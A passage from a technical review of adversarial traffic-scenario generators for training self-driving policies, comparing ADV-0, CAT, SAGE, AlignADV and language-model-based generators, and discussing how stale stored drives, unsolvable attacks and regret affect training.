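ADV-0 averages this loss over a batch of pairs. At the start the generator equals its frozen copy, so $h$ is zero for every path and the loss is 0.693 for every pair. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred path more likely and the rejected path less likely, relative to the frozen copy. If the preferred path becomes twice as likely and the rejected path half as likely, the loss falls only to 0.659 at ADV-0's temperature for this step, 0.05. Training can therefore still lower the loss by nearly as much by going further in the same direction.

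Each pair records only which path ranked higher, so a gap of 6 points and a gap of 60 produce the same label. If one path always wins, the loss has no minimum at which training would stop. In theory the frozen copy keeps the generator close to ordinary traffic, but in practice the very small learning rate ($5 \times 10^{-6}$) and the short bursts of training are probably much of the reason it stays close.

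The 32 candidates in a scene form 496 possible pairs, of which ADV-0 considers up to eight. It drops a pair if the proxy returns differ by 5 points or less, since the proxy might then have the order wrong. It also requires the two paths to be more than 2 metres apart, so that the network learns from distinct attacks. About four pairs per scene pass the return filter. With no minimum difference in returns, nearly all eight pass, and agents trained against the resulting generator crash slightly more often (25.5% of test episodes, compared with 24.0%).

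### Refreshing the labels

After every five agent updates, the generator trains for five passes, in batches of 32 scenes. In each pass it proposes new candidates, and the program scores them against the latest stored paths, forms new pairs and updates the generator's network. The generator then stays fixed while the agent trains.

In the cut-in example, C would win its comparisons at first, and the generator would propose more paths like it. Once the agent brakes early and the buffer contains those drives, C barely hurts the agent's performance and begins to lose to B. The same loss then trains the generator to propose paths like C less often.

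A test with TD3 agents shows how much this refreshing matters. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares ADV-0 with a generator that had the same amount of training, but on pairs labelled only once, using the untrained agent. Agents trained against this generator crashed in 37.8% of test episodes, compared with 25.5% for full ADV-0 and 31.4% for a version whose generator never learned. Specializing the generator in the untrained agent's mistakes therefore led to more crashes than not specializing it. The figures are averages over five random seeds for a single learning algorithm.

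Most of the attack's strength comes from using the buffer to choose among the generator's proposed paths, and training the generator adds about 4 percentage points to the collision rate. Against a policy trained on recorded traffic, the original DenseTNT caused a collision in 12.5% of scenes when paths were chosen by its own probabilities. Choosing by proxy return raised this to 36.3%, and training the generator as well raised it to 40.7%.

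The kind of attack changed more. The share of scenarios with less than 0.4 seconds to a collision rose from 54% to 69%. The share from the rarest groups of traffic movements rose from 14% to 25%, as it should if the agent's weaknesses are moving into rare behaviour. The generator's attacks also became less likely under ordinary traffic as the agent improved. A million training steps took 5.9 hours with a learning generator and 4.5 hours without one.

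### How accurate is the proxy?

The stored paths show what the agent did against earlier traffic, but the real agent can react to the new attack. To measure the resulting error, ADV-0 stopped training at four points in each of five runs and simulated all 32 candidates for each of 20 new scenes against the current agent, producing 12,800 drives with known returns.

The rank correlation between proxy and simulated returns was 0.77, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The proxy correctly ordered 80% of pairs whose simulated returns differed by more than 5 points. It ranked the most damaging candidate first in 61% of cases and among the top four in 84%.

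Other estimators had lower rank correlations: 0.71 for a neural network trained to predict returns, 0.64 for looking up the return from the most similar past scenario, and 0.56 for a replay-only version, which apparently used just the agent's drive through recorded traffic. The gap between 0.56 and 0.77 suggests that recent paths hold much information that a drive in ordinary traffic lacks.

The next table gives the results when the agent drove against the attack that each method selected.

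| Basis for choosing the attack | Agent's return | Crashes | Failures without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the prior | 43.2 | 31% | 7% |
| Collisions only | 34.6 | 57% | 8% |
| Proxy return | 29.9 | 51% | 21% |
| Exact simulation | 27.6 | 54% | 23% |

Choosing scenarios by exact simulation lowers the agent's return by 15.6 points compared with choosing at random, and choosing by the proxy lowers it by 13.3 points, or 85% as much. The proxy puts one pair in five in the wrong order, but this seems to do little harm. Agents trained against the generator ended with an average return of 46.1 when the training pairs were labelled by the proxy and 46.3 when they were labelled by exact simulation. Preference learning uses only the order within each pair, so errors in the estimated returns matter only when they reverse that order.

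### Stalls and departures from the route

Even without a crash, the agent loses return if it stops at a junction and never moves off, or if it swerves away from its route to avoid a collision. In one published example, the agent is driving straight on when a vehicle crosses in front of it. The agent leaves the centre of its lane, avoids the collision and makes no further progress, so its return stops growing. CAT would count that drive as a failed attack because there was no collision.

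In the table, attacks chosen by proxy return, the wider objective, cause somewhat fewer crashes than attacks chosen for collisions alone, but more than twice as many other failures. They also leave the agent with a lower return. The agent therefore practises on a broader set of problems.

However, the proxy finds these problems only indirectly. Its terms for progress, finishing and leaving the road all come from the stored path, which is the same for every candidate, so a candidate can change the score only by overlapping with that path. A lorry that blocks a junction without touching any stored path would be scored as harmless, because the stored car drives on as before. The other terms affect the ranking by determining how much a collision changes the score, and the change is largest when the collision comes early in a drive that would otherwise have succeeded. A vehicle that cuts off the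 route early probably also gives a reacting agent the most reason to stop or swerve, which would explain the 21%.

### Generators that use language models

A return measures how much an attack hurts the agent's performance, but not why the agent failed. Returns also can't lead the generator to attacks that the traffic model would never produce. Several groups have used language models, or vision-language models that accept images as well as text, for part of the generator's work. These systems differ greatly in how much information they have about the agent.

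*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to decide which vehicle should attack, a choice that CAT takes from labels in the dataset. The model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, wrote a short program that selects attackers based on the states of the surrounding vehicles. After a simulated test, the model was given the program and its attack success rate, suggested improvements and rewrote the program. This was repeated over eight rounds, with up to 11 attempts in each. The process took 4.4 hours on average and ended before the agent's training began.

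The language model therefore receives only a success rate, not a record of the agent's driving. LLM-attacker uses the agent's recent paths in the next step, when it calculates the chosen vehicles' movements with CAT's factorization and a trajectory buffer that changes during training. As the agent develops, LLM-attacker adapts how the vehicles attack but not which vehicles it chooses as attackers.

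Choosing the right attacker helps. A single vehicle selected by the language model's program hit the car driven by a trained policy in 45% of scenes, compared with 38% for the vehicle with the shortest time to collision and 22% for a random vehicle. With five attackers, every selection method except random choice caused a collision in 54% or 55% of scenes, so the program had almost no advantage over simple rules. Training with two attackers gave the best safety results. When the program chose them, the agent crashed in 8.8% of ordinary test scenes, compared with 19.5% when a physics-based rule chose them and 22.6% when the agent trained only on recorded traffic. Mei and colleagues averaged these results over three runs.

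*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to make another vehicle's path more dangerous. Fixed rules pick the vehicle nearest to the agent and assign it a manoeuvre, such as a cut-in if it is ahead in the next lane. Another simple rule supplies an ordinary future path. Gemini, without any extra training, then edits that path using a view of the scene from above. Further steps smooth the result and make sure that a real vehicle could follow it.

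Gemini receives the recent movements of both vehicles in the current episode, but Chen and colleagues describe no store of past episodes or failures. VILTA responds to where the agent is and has no information about the agent's weaknesses. It would use the same attack against an agent that always brakes too late and one that always swerves too far if both were in the same position.

The editing seems useful, since in 100 sampled cases edited paths came closer to the agent than paths Gemini wrote from scratch, which were varied but no more threatening than ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues also varied how often the agent met these scenarios. The agent crashed in 50% of difficult test episodes after training with one hard scenario for every two normal ones, and in 30% with one for every eight. They recommend one to eight, although ratios of one to four and one to 16 gave almost the same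 crash rates (27% and 30%), and each figure comes from only three seeds.

*CurricuVLM* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to describe unsafe moments from the agent's training in words. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, then looked for weaknesses that recurred across the descriptions and recommended what the agent should practise, and the generator changed the surrounding traffic accordingly. This lets CurricuVLM connect failures from different roads, which ADV-0 can't do directly with its separate buffers.

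SPHINX reads the most detailed record. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, argue that a crash or a low return is too coarse a signal, because two crashes with the same return may have different causes. One car may have noticed an oncoming vehicle too late, while another saw it in time but kept changing its mind about which way to steer. SPHINX therefore collects evidence from each frame of the current policy's drives:

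- a map of the image regions that most influenced the decision, and the share of that influence that fell on irrelevant things such as sky or buildings
- the policy's uncertainty, estimated from how much its commands vary over repeated passes through the network
- the change in steering, throttle and brake since the previous frame
- the positions and movements of other road users

SPHINX flags suspicious frames using a weighted sum of irrelevant attention, uncertainty and abrupt control, then groups neighbouring ones into short windows. A vision-language model labels the behaviour in each window as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and explains the likely cause. A language model then plans a new scenario around that cause. SPHINX repairs or rejects plans that the simulator can't run, that break the laws of physics or that make other traffic break the rules of the road. It also rejects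 scenarios that no longer provoke the diagnosed failure. It adds the rest to the training data and, after retraining, repeats the process with new drives.

ADV-0 needs such a diagnosis less, because it only alters one vehicle's path in an existing scene and the agent learns from the outcome. A diagnosis is more useful when the generator has to invent a whole scene, because it narrows an enormous range of possibilities. SPHINX's diagnosis requires access to the policy network's internals, whereas CAT and ADV-0 need only the car's path.

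Do and colleagues retrained four driving systems and tested them on critical scenes such as cut-ins and sudden braking. After training with SPHINX, the systems completed between 86% and 93% of the scenes without an infraction, compared with 58% to 70% after training with LLM-attacker. The test scenes came from all the generators, including SPHINX. The methods also differ in how they build and check scenarios, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the diagnosis. In a smaller test of the diagnosis itself, the researchers hid the image regions that SPHINX had marked as influential, and the car's steering changed clearly. Hiding the same number of random patches had almost no effect. This suggests that SPHINX's maps show what the policy responds to, though the test covered a single sequence of 13 frames.

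## How quickly does a stored episode go out of date?

CAT and ADV-0 choose attacks by comparing them with paths the agent has already driven, and this comparison can be wrong for two reasons. The first is staleness, which occurs when the agent has learned since it drove a path and would now drive differently. The second is missing reaction. A stored path records what the agent did in earlier traffic, so it can collide with a new attack that the real agent might have avoided by braking. This error affects even a path that the current policy has just driven.

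Newer paths reduce staleness but do little about missing reaction, which requires a simulation or a model of how the agent responds.

### The age of the stored paths

CAT picks each episode's base scenario at random from 400, so a given scenario comes up about once every 400 episodes. For each scenario, CAT stores the agent's five latest paths. On average, the newest is 400 episodes old and the oldest 2,000, with a mean age of 1,200. Because scenarios are picked at random, these ages vary, and in one scenario in ten the oldest path is more than 3,200 episodes old. These ages are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' settings, not measured.

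A run of a million steps has at least 11,000 episodes, so one buffer can cover up to 18% of training. Outdated episodes are a bigger problem early in training. After 2,000 episodes, about half of the scenarios should still include a path from the first 500, when the agent had hardly begun to learn. That share should fall to about 5% after 4,000 episodes.

How quickly a stored episode goes out of date depends on how fast the policy changes. Mei and colleagues saved a driving policy at regular intervals during training, gave every saved version the same 149 traffic situations, and compared the steering and acceleration each chose. Early versions behaved very differently from later ones, but near the end of training successive versions behaved almost identically. A path that is 1,200 episodes old may therefore be worthless early in training and fairly accurate near the end. Even then, a slight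 change in braking can turn a collision into a near miss, and a comparison over 149 situations could fail to show it.

Adding scenarios makes the stored paths older. With 4,000 scenarios instead of 400, a run of 11,000 episodes would visit each one about three times, and most buffers would never fill. The agent would see more varied roads, but the generator would have older evidence of how the agent drives on each one.

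### How long an outdated attack survives

Suppose that all five stored paths on some road show the agent holding its speed, and that they count equally. An early cut-in with a prior of 0.2 hits the agent on all five. The agent then learns on other roads to brake for cut-ins like this. Braking exposes it to a different attack, which has a prior of 0.1. This attack would hit at the same time step as the cut-in, so CAT's discount for late collisions doesn't affect the comparison. Without that discount, the scores change as follows.

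| New paths in the buffer | Score of the old attack | Score of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 |

The generator switches only after four new paths have entered the buffer. Until then, the agent keeps meeting a cut-in it can already handle. A scenario comes up roughly 28 times in a run of 11,000 episodes, so these four visits span about 1,600 episodes and make up a seventh of the agent's practice in that scenario. The agent practises its new braking on these visits, but they can't expose the weakness that came with it.

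In general, with $m$ new paths among the $N$ in the buffer, CAT switches when

$$\frac{m}{N} > \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{old}} + p_{\text{new}}}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the priors of the two attacks. If the priors are equal, three new paths are enough. If the new attack is a quarter as likely as the old one, or less, all five paths have to change. The delay can't be longer than that, because the old attack scores zero once the last old path has gone.

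Rare attacks therefore take longest to appear. This is a problem because an improving agent's remaining weaknesses tend to lie in rare traffic, although by then the policy is also changing more slowly. ADV-0 has a shorter delay in this example because its score leaves out the prior. If both attacks reduce the agent's return by the same amount, ADV-0 switches after three new paths.

### Noise against lag

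A buffer with only one path would switch at once, but a single drive may be unrepresentative. Suppose an agent has stopped learning and takes one path on 80% of its drives and another on 20%. Two attacks have equal priors, and each hits a different path at the same time step, so the attack on the common path is better. The last column below gives the chance that the stored paths favour the wrong attack, with ties broken at random. The other columns use CAT's 400 scenarios and the priors of 0.2 and 0.1 from the previous example.

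| Stored paths ($N$) | Mean age in episodes | Visits before the switch | Wrong attack chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 1,200 | 4 | 6% |
| 10 | 2,200 | 7 | 2% |
| 20 | 4,200 | 14 | 0.2% |

Going from one path to five removes most of the noise. Beyond five, the gain is small while the lag keeps growing in proportion to $N$, so CAT's choice of five looks sensible, at least for an agent as variable as this one. An agent that drives almost the same way every time would need fewer.

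The published comparison of one stored path with five doesn't show which is better for a learning agent. Zhang and colleagues found that the larger buffer helped CAT hit the two drivers that could respond to traffic, but neither driver was learning. The comparison therefore measured the benefit of extra paths but not the harm from older paths going out of date as the agent learns.

A generator could also keep five paths and give the recent ones more weight. If each path counted half as much as the next newer one, CAT would switch after two new paths instead of four in the example. The result would be noisier, because the five paths would carry only about as much information as 2.8 equally weighted ones.

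CAT's weights don't correct for a path's age. Each weight is the probability the policy gave to its actions when it drove the path, and it stays the same afterwards. Recomputing the weights with the current policy would reduce the influence of outdated driving, but a single path would still usually dominate, because each weight is the product of action probabilities over about 80 time steps.

The most direct way to avoid using a stale episode is to have the agent drive through the scenario again just before each attack. This doubles the amount of driving, and the agent's reaction to the attack is still unknown because the extra drive takes place before the attack exists.

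### When the agent can react

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, which introduced ADV-0, tests generators using a fresh drive. The agent first drives through the recorded traffic, the generator plans an attack against the agent's path, and the agent then drives again with the attack in place. The agent's policy is the same on both drives, so a failed attack can't be due to a stale episode.

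In earlier tests of their own generator, SAGE, Nie and colleagues compared generators against a replayed human path and against a trained agent. The table shows the share of attacks that caused a collision in each set of tests. AdvTrajOpt is a 2022 method that directly optimizes the adversary's path.

| Generator | SAGE tests: replayed path | SAGE tests: trained agent | ADV-0 tests: replayed path | ADV-0 tests: trained agent |
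|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that blocks the route | 100% | 65.57% | 100% | 69.64% |
| CAT | 94.85% | 30.33% | 90.08% | 36.84% |
| SAGE, most aggressive setting | 76.15% | 28.42% | 74.53% | 35.40% |
| AdvTrajOpt | 70.46% | 19.40% | 69.64% | 28.95% |

CAT nearly always finds a path that crosses the replayed one, but about two thirds of its attacks fail against an agent that can respond. Even without an attack, the trained agent in the ADV-0 tests crashed in 17% of scenes, so CAT's attacks raised its crash rate by only 20 percentage points. All seven generators in the SAGE tests did worse against the trained agent than against the replayed path.

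Reaction may not explain the whole drop. A trained agent takes a different path from the human driver, and ordinary traffic may have fewer ways to reach it. The agent in the ADV-0 tests was a PPO policy, which can also drive differently from one attempt to the next. That randomness can't be the main cause, though, because CAT's rate fell almost as far, to 43%, against a car that follows fixed rules for keeping its distance.

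The fixed rule loses only about a third of its hits. It places the adversary at points along the agent's route to leave as little drivable space as possible, so braking or swerving often doesn't help. Choosing attacks by how well they work against a reacting agent could therefore favour attacks the agent cannot avoid, which are poor training material.

Stored paths can also contain reactions to vehicles that are no longer in the scenario. In the earlier worked example for CAT, the agent learned to brake for candidate C, let it in and speed up again. CAT then chose candidate B because B would hit the agent as it sped up. But C isn't there when the agent drives against B, so the agent has no reason to brake for C and may never reach the place where B was supposed to hit it.

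### What the errors cost in training

ADV-0 compared stored-path estimates with 12,800 simulated drives and found that the estimates put 80% of clearly different pairs in the right order. This test probably measures the effect of stored paths not reacting more than the effect of staleness, because the scenes were held out from training and their paths can't have accumulated over thousands of training episodes in the usual way. Accuracy could be lower in normal training, especially near the start.

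More accurate labels for the generator's training pairs would have gained little. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that labelling the pairs by exact simulation, which removes the errors that arise because stored paths are stale and don't react, barely raised the agents' return and lowered their crash rate only from 24.0% to 23.7%. Adding 10% noise to the stored-path estimates raised the crash rate only to 24.3%.

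These results apply to labels that the program renews throughout training. Never renewing them does a lot of damage. The TD3 agents whose generator learned only from the untrained agent's mistakes crashed in 37.8% of test episodes, compared with 34.4% for agents trained on recorded traffic with no adversary, though they completed slightly more of their routes (72% compared with 67%). Staleness stops mattering much somewhere between labels that never change and labels that follow the agent closely, but results from these two extremes don't show where.

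Errors matter more when the generator has to pick a single attack, because they can't average out over many pairs. A generator could use the stored paths to shortlist four candidates and simulate only those. Based on the 12,800 drives, it would find the most damaging attack 84% of the time if its simulations matched the later drive. This would take four extra drives per episode instead of 32.

### Learning to predict failures

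Another approach is to train a model to predict whether the agent will fail. Uesato and colleagues did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). A well-trained agent fails so rarely that random tests may never find a failure, but less robust versions from earlier in its training fail often. The researchers trained a network on those earlier failures and used it to decide where to test the finished agent. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

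Old episodes are useful here because they contain many failures. The method assumes that the finished agent still fails in the same kinds of situation, only less often. If training has removed the early weaknesses and created others, a predictor trained only on early failures will direct the search to the wrong situations.

In 2023, Niu and colleagues used failure prediction to choose training scenarios in a driving method called Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula. In each round, they estimated how likely the car, as trained so far, was to crash in each scenario of a large existing library. They then trained it more on the scenarios where a crash seemed more likely.

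AlignADV, which Mei and colleagues described in June 2026, is a more elaborate version of this idea. They call selection from past results "lagging" because a policy's ability in a scenario can change considerably between visits. A scenario that the agent failed long ago may keep a high priority after the agent has learned elsewhere to handle it, and an old success can hide the later loss of a skill.

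### How AlignADV examines the current policy

AlignADV obtains new information about the policy without a new drive by giving the current network a situation and recording the action it would take. This takes much less computation than a simulation because no motion has to be simulated and the situations don't have to follow one another.

The 149 situations in the comparison of saved policies serve this purpose. Mei and colleagues chose them from a large collection of states in ordinary traffic. Some are the centres of clusters of similar states, so that together they represent common driving conditions. The others are states with very little time left before a collision. The policy's answers form what the researchers call its behavioral fingerprint:

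$$\mathbf{f}_\theta = \left(\pi_\theta(s^{(1)}),\ \pi_\theta(s^{(2)}),\ \dots,\ \pi_\theta(s^{(149)})\right)$$

Each answer consists of an acceleration and a steering command, so the fingerprint is a list of 298 numbers. In a separate test, a small network used only this list to predict a policy's average success rate over a library of scenarios. Across 146 policies, its predictions were off by 2.2 percentage points on average. This error may be misleadingly low if neighbouring versions from the same training run ended up in both the training and test data, because such versions can be almost identical.

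To predict which scenarios the agent will fail, AlignADV uses stored episodes, since an average success rate doesn't identify those scenarios. For each scenario, it takes 20 states from an earlier drive, including the opening moments, the moments closest to a collision and others spread evenly over the drive. It then runs the current policy on each state to see what the agent would do.

AlignADV also estimates how good those actions are. The agent's own learning algorithm has two critics, networks that estimate the future return from an action. Critics tend to overestimate returns early in training, so AlignADV adds four more from two expert policies that Mei and colleagues trained beforehand. A final network combines the fingerprint, the 20 actions and the six estimates for each action into $\hat{p}$, the predicted probability that the agent will complete the scenario successfully.

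To train this predictor, Mei and colleagues ran saved policies from different stages of learning. For each example, they took the states from an earlier policy's drive, and the actions and actual outcome from the next saved policy. This trained the predictor on the same kind of mismatch it would meet later, between old situations and a newer driver. They then froze the predictor throughout the agent's training, but suggest updating it along with the agent in future work.

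### What is still old

During training, AlignADV recalculates its predictions every 25,000 simulation steps, or about 40 times in a million-step run. It then samples scenario $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{1 - \hat{p}_i}{\sum_j (1 - \hat{p}_j)}$$

If a library had three scenarios with predicted success rates of 90%, 60% and 20%, the agent would practise them 8%, 31% and 62% of the time. A scenario that no driver could survive would get the highest weight, so the rule relies on AlignADV separately training the generator to avoid such scenarios.

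These predictions use current actions but older situations. AlignADV starts with 382 base scenarios and keeps up to five adversarial versions of each. In the second half of training, 90% of episodes create a new version, which the agent drives once and rarely sees again. If the base scenarios were sampled evenly, the states stored for these versions would be about 1,270 episodes old on average. CAT's paths are about the same age, at 1,200 episodes.

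AlignADV makes better use of stored episodes because it replaces the old policy's actions with new ones, but it can't update what those new actions would lead to. Suppose that in the stored drive the car kept its speed and was beside a merging lorry after two seconds. The current policy would brake after one second and never be beside the lorry, but AlignADV still queries the policy for its action there. Mei and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a policy changes only a little from one update to the next. That argument is weaker when a thousand episodes separate the stored drive from the current policy.

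### Does prediction choose better scenarios?

The predictor correctly predicted success or failure in 72.9% of cases. Given one drive that succeeded and one that failed, it rated the failure as riskier 78.6% of the time. It did best on the cases that matter most for choosing training scenarios, since 88.5% of the tenth it ranked most likely to fail did fail. A simple rule based on the lowest critic estimate reached 79.6% on that measure.

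The fingerprint seems to contribute little, although Mei and colleagues call it essential. Removing it lowered accuracy only from 72.9% to 72.8%, and the hit rate in the riskiest tenth from 88.5% to 87.4%. Removing the sequence of critic estimates lowered accuracy to 69.7%. The fingerprint probably matters less because it is the same for every scenario at a given moment. It can indicate how good the policy is overall, but it adds little to the scenario-specific actions for ranking scenarios.

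The researchers then compared four ways of choosing scenarios during training, all with the same generator. The fixed score ranks scenarios by complexity and risk, without using any information about the agent.

| Scenarios chosen by | Crashes in normal traffic | Crashes in adversarial traffic | Steps to fall below 16% crashes in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14.79% | 33.27% | 693,000 |
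| Fixed score | 14.70% | 35.50% | 876,000 |
| The agent's past results | 14.85% | 34.97% | 913,000 |
| Predicted failure | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,000 |

Choosing by past results made the final agent no safer than choosing at random. It did bring the agent's crash rate in adversarial traffic below 36% sooner, after 785,000 steps instead of 895,000, but it slowed progress in normal traffic. Records that were often too old to be useful would explain these results, but so could a poorly designed selection rule.

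Prediction gave the lowest crash rates and the fastest learning. Compared with random choice, it lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 3 percentage points, or about three of the 98 test scenes. In adversarial traffic it lowered the rate by 1.9 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 3.5 points between training runs with prediction. The gain in speed is clearer, as prediction needed 19% fewer steps than random choice in normal traffic and 27% fewer in adversarial traffic.

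It is harder to say how much of this comes from up-to-date information. The predictor also uses two expert policies, which the rule based on past results does not, and these might help even if all the predictor's information about the agent were old. A direct test would be to train the same predictor with the earlier policy's actions and critic estimates instead of the current ones.

A learned predictor is not always better than stored paths. In the ADV-0 experiments, a neural network trained to predict returns ranked candidate attacks less accurately than the simple geometric comparison did. AlignADV uses its predictor to choose which existing scenario the agent should practise. The predictor can't score 32 new paths that the agent has never encountered, because it needs states from an earlier drive in the scenario. To choose among those paths, AlignADV still uses CAT's factorization, which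 needs an estimate of the agent's path.

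## Which of the agent's failures are worth training on?

An attack that nobody could survive gives the agent nothing to learn, because every action earns nearly the same return. If a lorry closes the only gap, the agent might crash after 20 metres whatever it does. Braking, swerving and holding speed would then all earn about 19 points under CAT's rewards. A generator designed only to make the agent fail will still favour such attacks.

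Such scenarios can also do harm. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per metre and loses 10 for a crash, the penalty in ADV-0's return estimates. If the lorry hits it 5 metres after it sets off, driving earns −5 points and standing still earns 0, so the agent learns to stand still. Because the same network drives on every road, this habit can spread to roads where setting off is safe. With CAT's penalty of 1 point, however, setting off scores higher than standing still once the car covers more than a metre.

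Nie and colleagues may have found a mild form of this. They trained one agent against the fixed rule that blocks the route and another on recorded traffic with no adversary. In adversarial test traffic, the agent trained against the rule crashed in 33% of episodes, compared with 44% for the other agent. But it drove about a third slower and completed 50% of its route on average, compared with 62%.

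### Letting an expert drive first

AlignADV checks whether a scenario is solvable by having a rule-based expert drive through it. The expert has privileged access to exactly where every other vehicle is about to go. It predicts its own movement with a simple model of a car and checks for overlaps with the other vehicles. If a collision is coming from the front or side, it brakes hard. If a vehicle is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear, it speeds up. Otherwise it follows its lane at roughly the speed of the faster traffic nearby.

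For each base scenario, the traffic model proposes 32 paths for the adversary, and the expert drives against each one in the simulator. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. Mei and colleagues then pair random solvable paths with random unsolvable ones and train the generator to prefer the solvable path, using the same loss that ADV-0 uses to make attacks stronger. If all 32 paths are solvable, they skip the scenario. If none is, they train the generator to prefer the path on which the expert got further. All this happens before the agent's training begins, so the expert's drives don't slow the training loop.

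The fine-tuning reduced unsolvable paths from 606 (3.95%) to 20 (0.13%). These percentages imply 15,360 paths in total, or 32 for each of the 480 scenes in the experiments, so the test probably included scenes used in the fine-tuning. The attacks stayed about as varied as before and just as close, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds.

Unsolvable attacks could make up far more than 4% of the agent's training, even though only 4% of these paths are unsolvable, because CAT doesn't choose paths at random. It picks the candidate it scores as most likely to cause a collision, which favors paths that nobody can avoid. The original 606 unsolvable paths would have been enough to put one in every scene.

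When base scenarios were chosen at random, agents trained with the fine-tuned generator completed 77.8% of their routes in normal traffic, compared with 75.7% for agents trained with CAT. They crashed in 14.8% of episodes, compared with 16.0% for CAT, a difference smaller than the usual variation between training runs. They also needed 27% fewer steps to bring their crash rate below 16%. The higher completion rate fits the idea that unsolvable scenarios make agents too cautious, but this gain is also small.

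### When the expert is too weak or too strong

A scenario is solvable if any policy could get through it safely, but AlignADV tests only one, an expert that follows its lane and never swerves. If a vehicle stops permanently halfway along an 80-metre route, the expert brakes safely behind it and completes 50% of the route, so AlignADV labels the path unsolvable. A driver who moved into the next lane would have passed the vehicle. The generator therefore learns to avoid scenarios from which the agent could have learned to steer around obstacles.

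This loss grows as the agent improves. Late in training, the agent may drive better than the expert, and the scenarios it still needs may be among those the expert failed. Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the expert with several more advanced ones. If a scenario counted as solvable whenever at least one survived, the filter would reject fewer good scenarios.

The expert can also be too strong because it knows the future. Suppose a car pulls out from behind a parked van half a second before impact. The expert starts braking before the car is visible. An agent that relies on its sensors could match this only by slowing down for every parked van. AlignADV would label the scenario solvable, yet training on it could encourage the excessive caution that the filter is meant to prevent.

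### Making the adversary obey the map

A solvable attack may still be poor practice for the agent if the adversary does something no real driver would, such as cutting across a pavement to reach the agent. SAGE, a generator by Nie and colleagues, addresses this by evaluating the adversary's driving.

The usual approach subtracts a penalty for breaking map rules, such as leaving the road or crossing a solid line. A strong enough attack can outweigh the penalty. If an illegal path scores 5 for aggression and loses 3 for leaving the road, its total of 2 still beats a legal path that scores 1. SAGE instead prefers any legal path to any illegal one. It compares two legal paths by

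$$R = w_{\text{adv}} R_{\text{adv}} - w_{\text{real}} P_{\text{real}}$$

where $R_{\text{adv}}$ measures the danger to the agent and $P_{\text{real}}$ penalizes unnatural driving. SAGE draws many such pairs from each group of candidates and trains the traffic model on them.

Nie and colleagues apply their map rules, which they call a hard constraint, only to the training pairs, so the finished generator can still propose an illegal path. Nearly 90% of its paths obeyed the map. The share was lower with a weighted penalty, and it collapsed with no map rule at all because the generator learned to take shortcuts off the road. A program can check a path against the map, so a final check could discard the remaining illegal paths.

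### Mixing an aggressive and a realistic generator

How aggressive the adversary should be depends on its purpose. A stress test may call for extreme behaviour, while a half-trained agent needs something milder. SAGE avoids training a new generator for each case. It fine-tunes two copies of the same traffic model, one that puts more weight on danger and one that puts more weight on realism, and then interpolates between their parameters:

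$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

At $\lambda = 0.25$, every parameter is a quarter of the way from its value in the realistic generator to its value in the aggressive one. The mixed network proposes candidate paths, and SAGE picks the one that best fits the chosen balance.

Averaging the parameters of two separately trained neural networks usually produces one that works badly, because networks can do the same job with very different parameters. But here both generators start from the same pretrained model and stay fairly close to it. Nie and colleagues prove that the interpolated generator falls short of the best generator for a given balance by at most a constant times the squared distance between the two sets of parameters. The proof assumes that the rewards are smooth and strongly concave in that region, which is hard to verify for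 a real network. In their experiments, mixing parameters also gave a better trade-off than mixing the generators' output paths. Mixing paths can fail when, for example, one path passes to the left of a traffic island and the other to the right, because their average goes straight over it.

When the car followed a replayed human path, SAGE's adversary hit it in 16% of scenes on the realistic setting, 50% on the middle setting and 76% on the aggressive setting. CAT's adversary hit it more often, but its penalty for crossing lines was more than eight times that of SAGE's aggressive setting (9.1 compared with 1.1), and its penalty for unnatural behaviour was six times as high.

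SAGE doesn't check that the agent can avoid failing. A generator could filter scenarios with both the map check and an expert's drive, starting with the map check because it takes much less work.

### Regret

A scenario can pass both filters even if the agent has already handled it a hundred times. To find scenarios that are still useful, many methods outside driving keep a score for each one based on recent results, without storing the agent's trajectories. These methods belong to a field called unsupervised environment design, which calls scenarios "levels".

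The best-known score is regret, the best achievable return in a scenario minus the return the agent gets:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \phi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \phi) - J(\pi, \phi)$$

If a cut-in makes the agent miss most of its route, but a better driver could finish, the regret is $80 - 19 = 61$ points. If the lorry makes a crash unavoidable, the regret is $19 - 19 = 0$. The agent's return is 19 in both scenarios, but it can learn only from the cut-in.

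The best achievable return is usually unknown, so *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates it with a second agent. Its method, PAIRED, trains a protagonist (the agent the training is meant to improve), an antagonist and a generator together. The generator builds a maze, and both agents attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. In the driving example, if the antagonist's best drive earned 80 points and the protagonist's four drives earned 19, 19, 19 and 80, the estimated regret would be about 46.

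The antagonist and the generator both try to increase this number, while the protagonist tries to reduce it. The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. A generator rewarded only for making the protagonist fail could simply wall off the exit.

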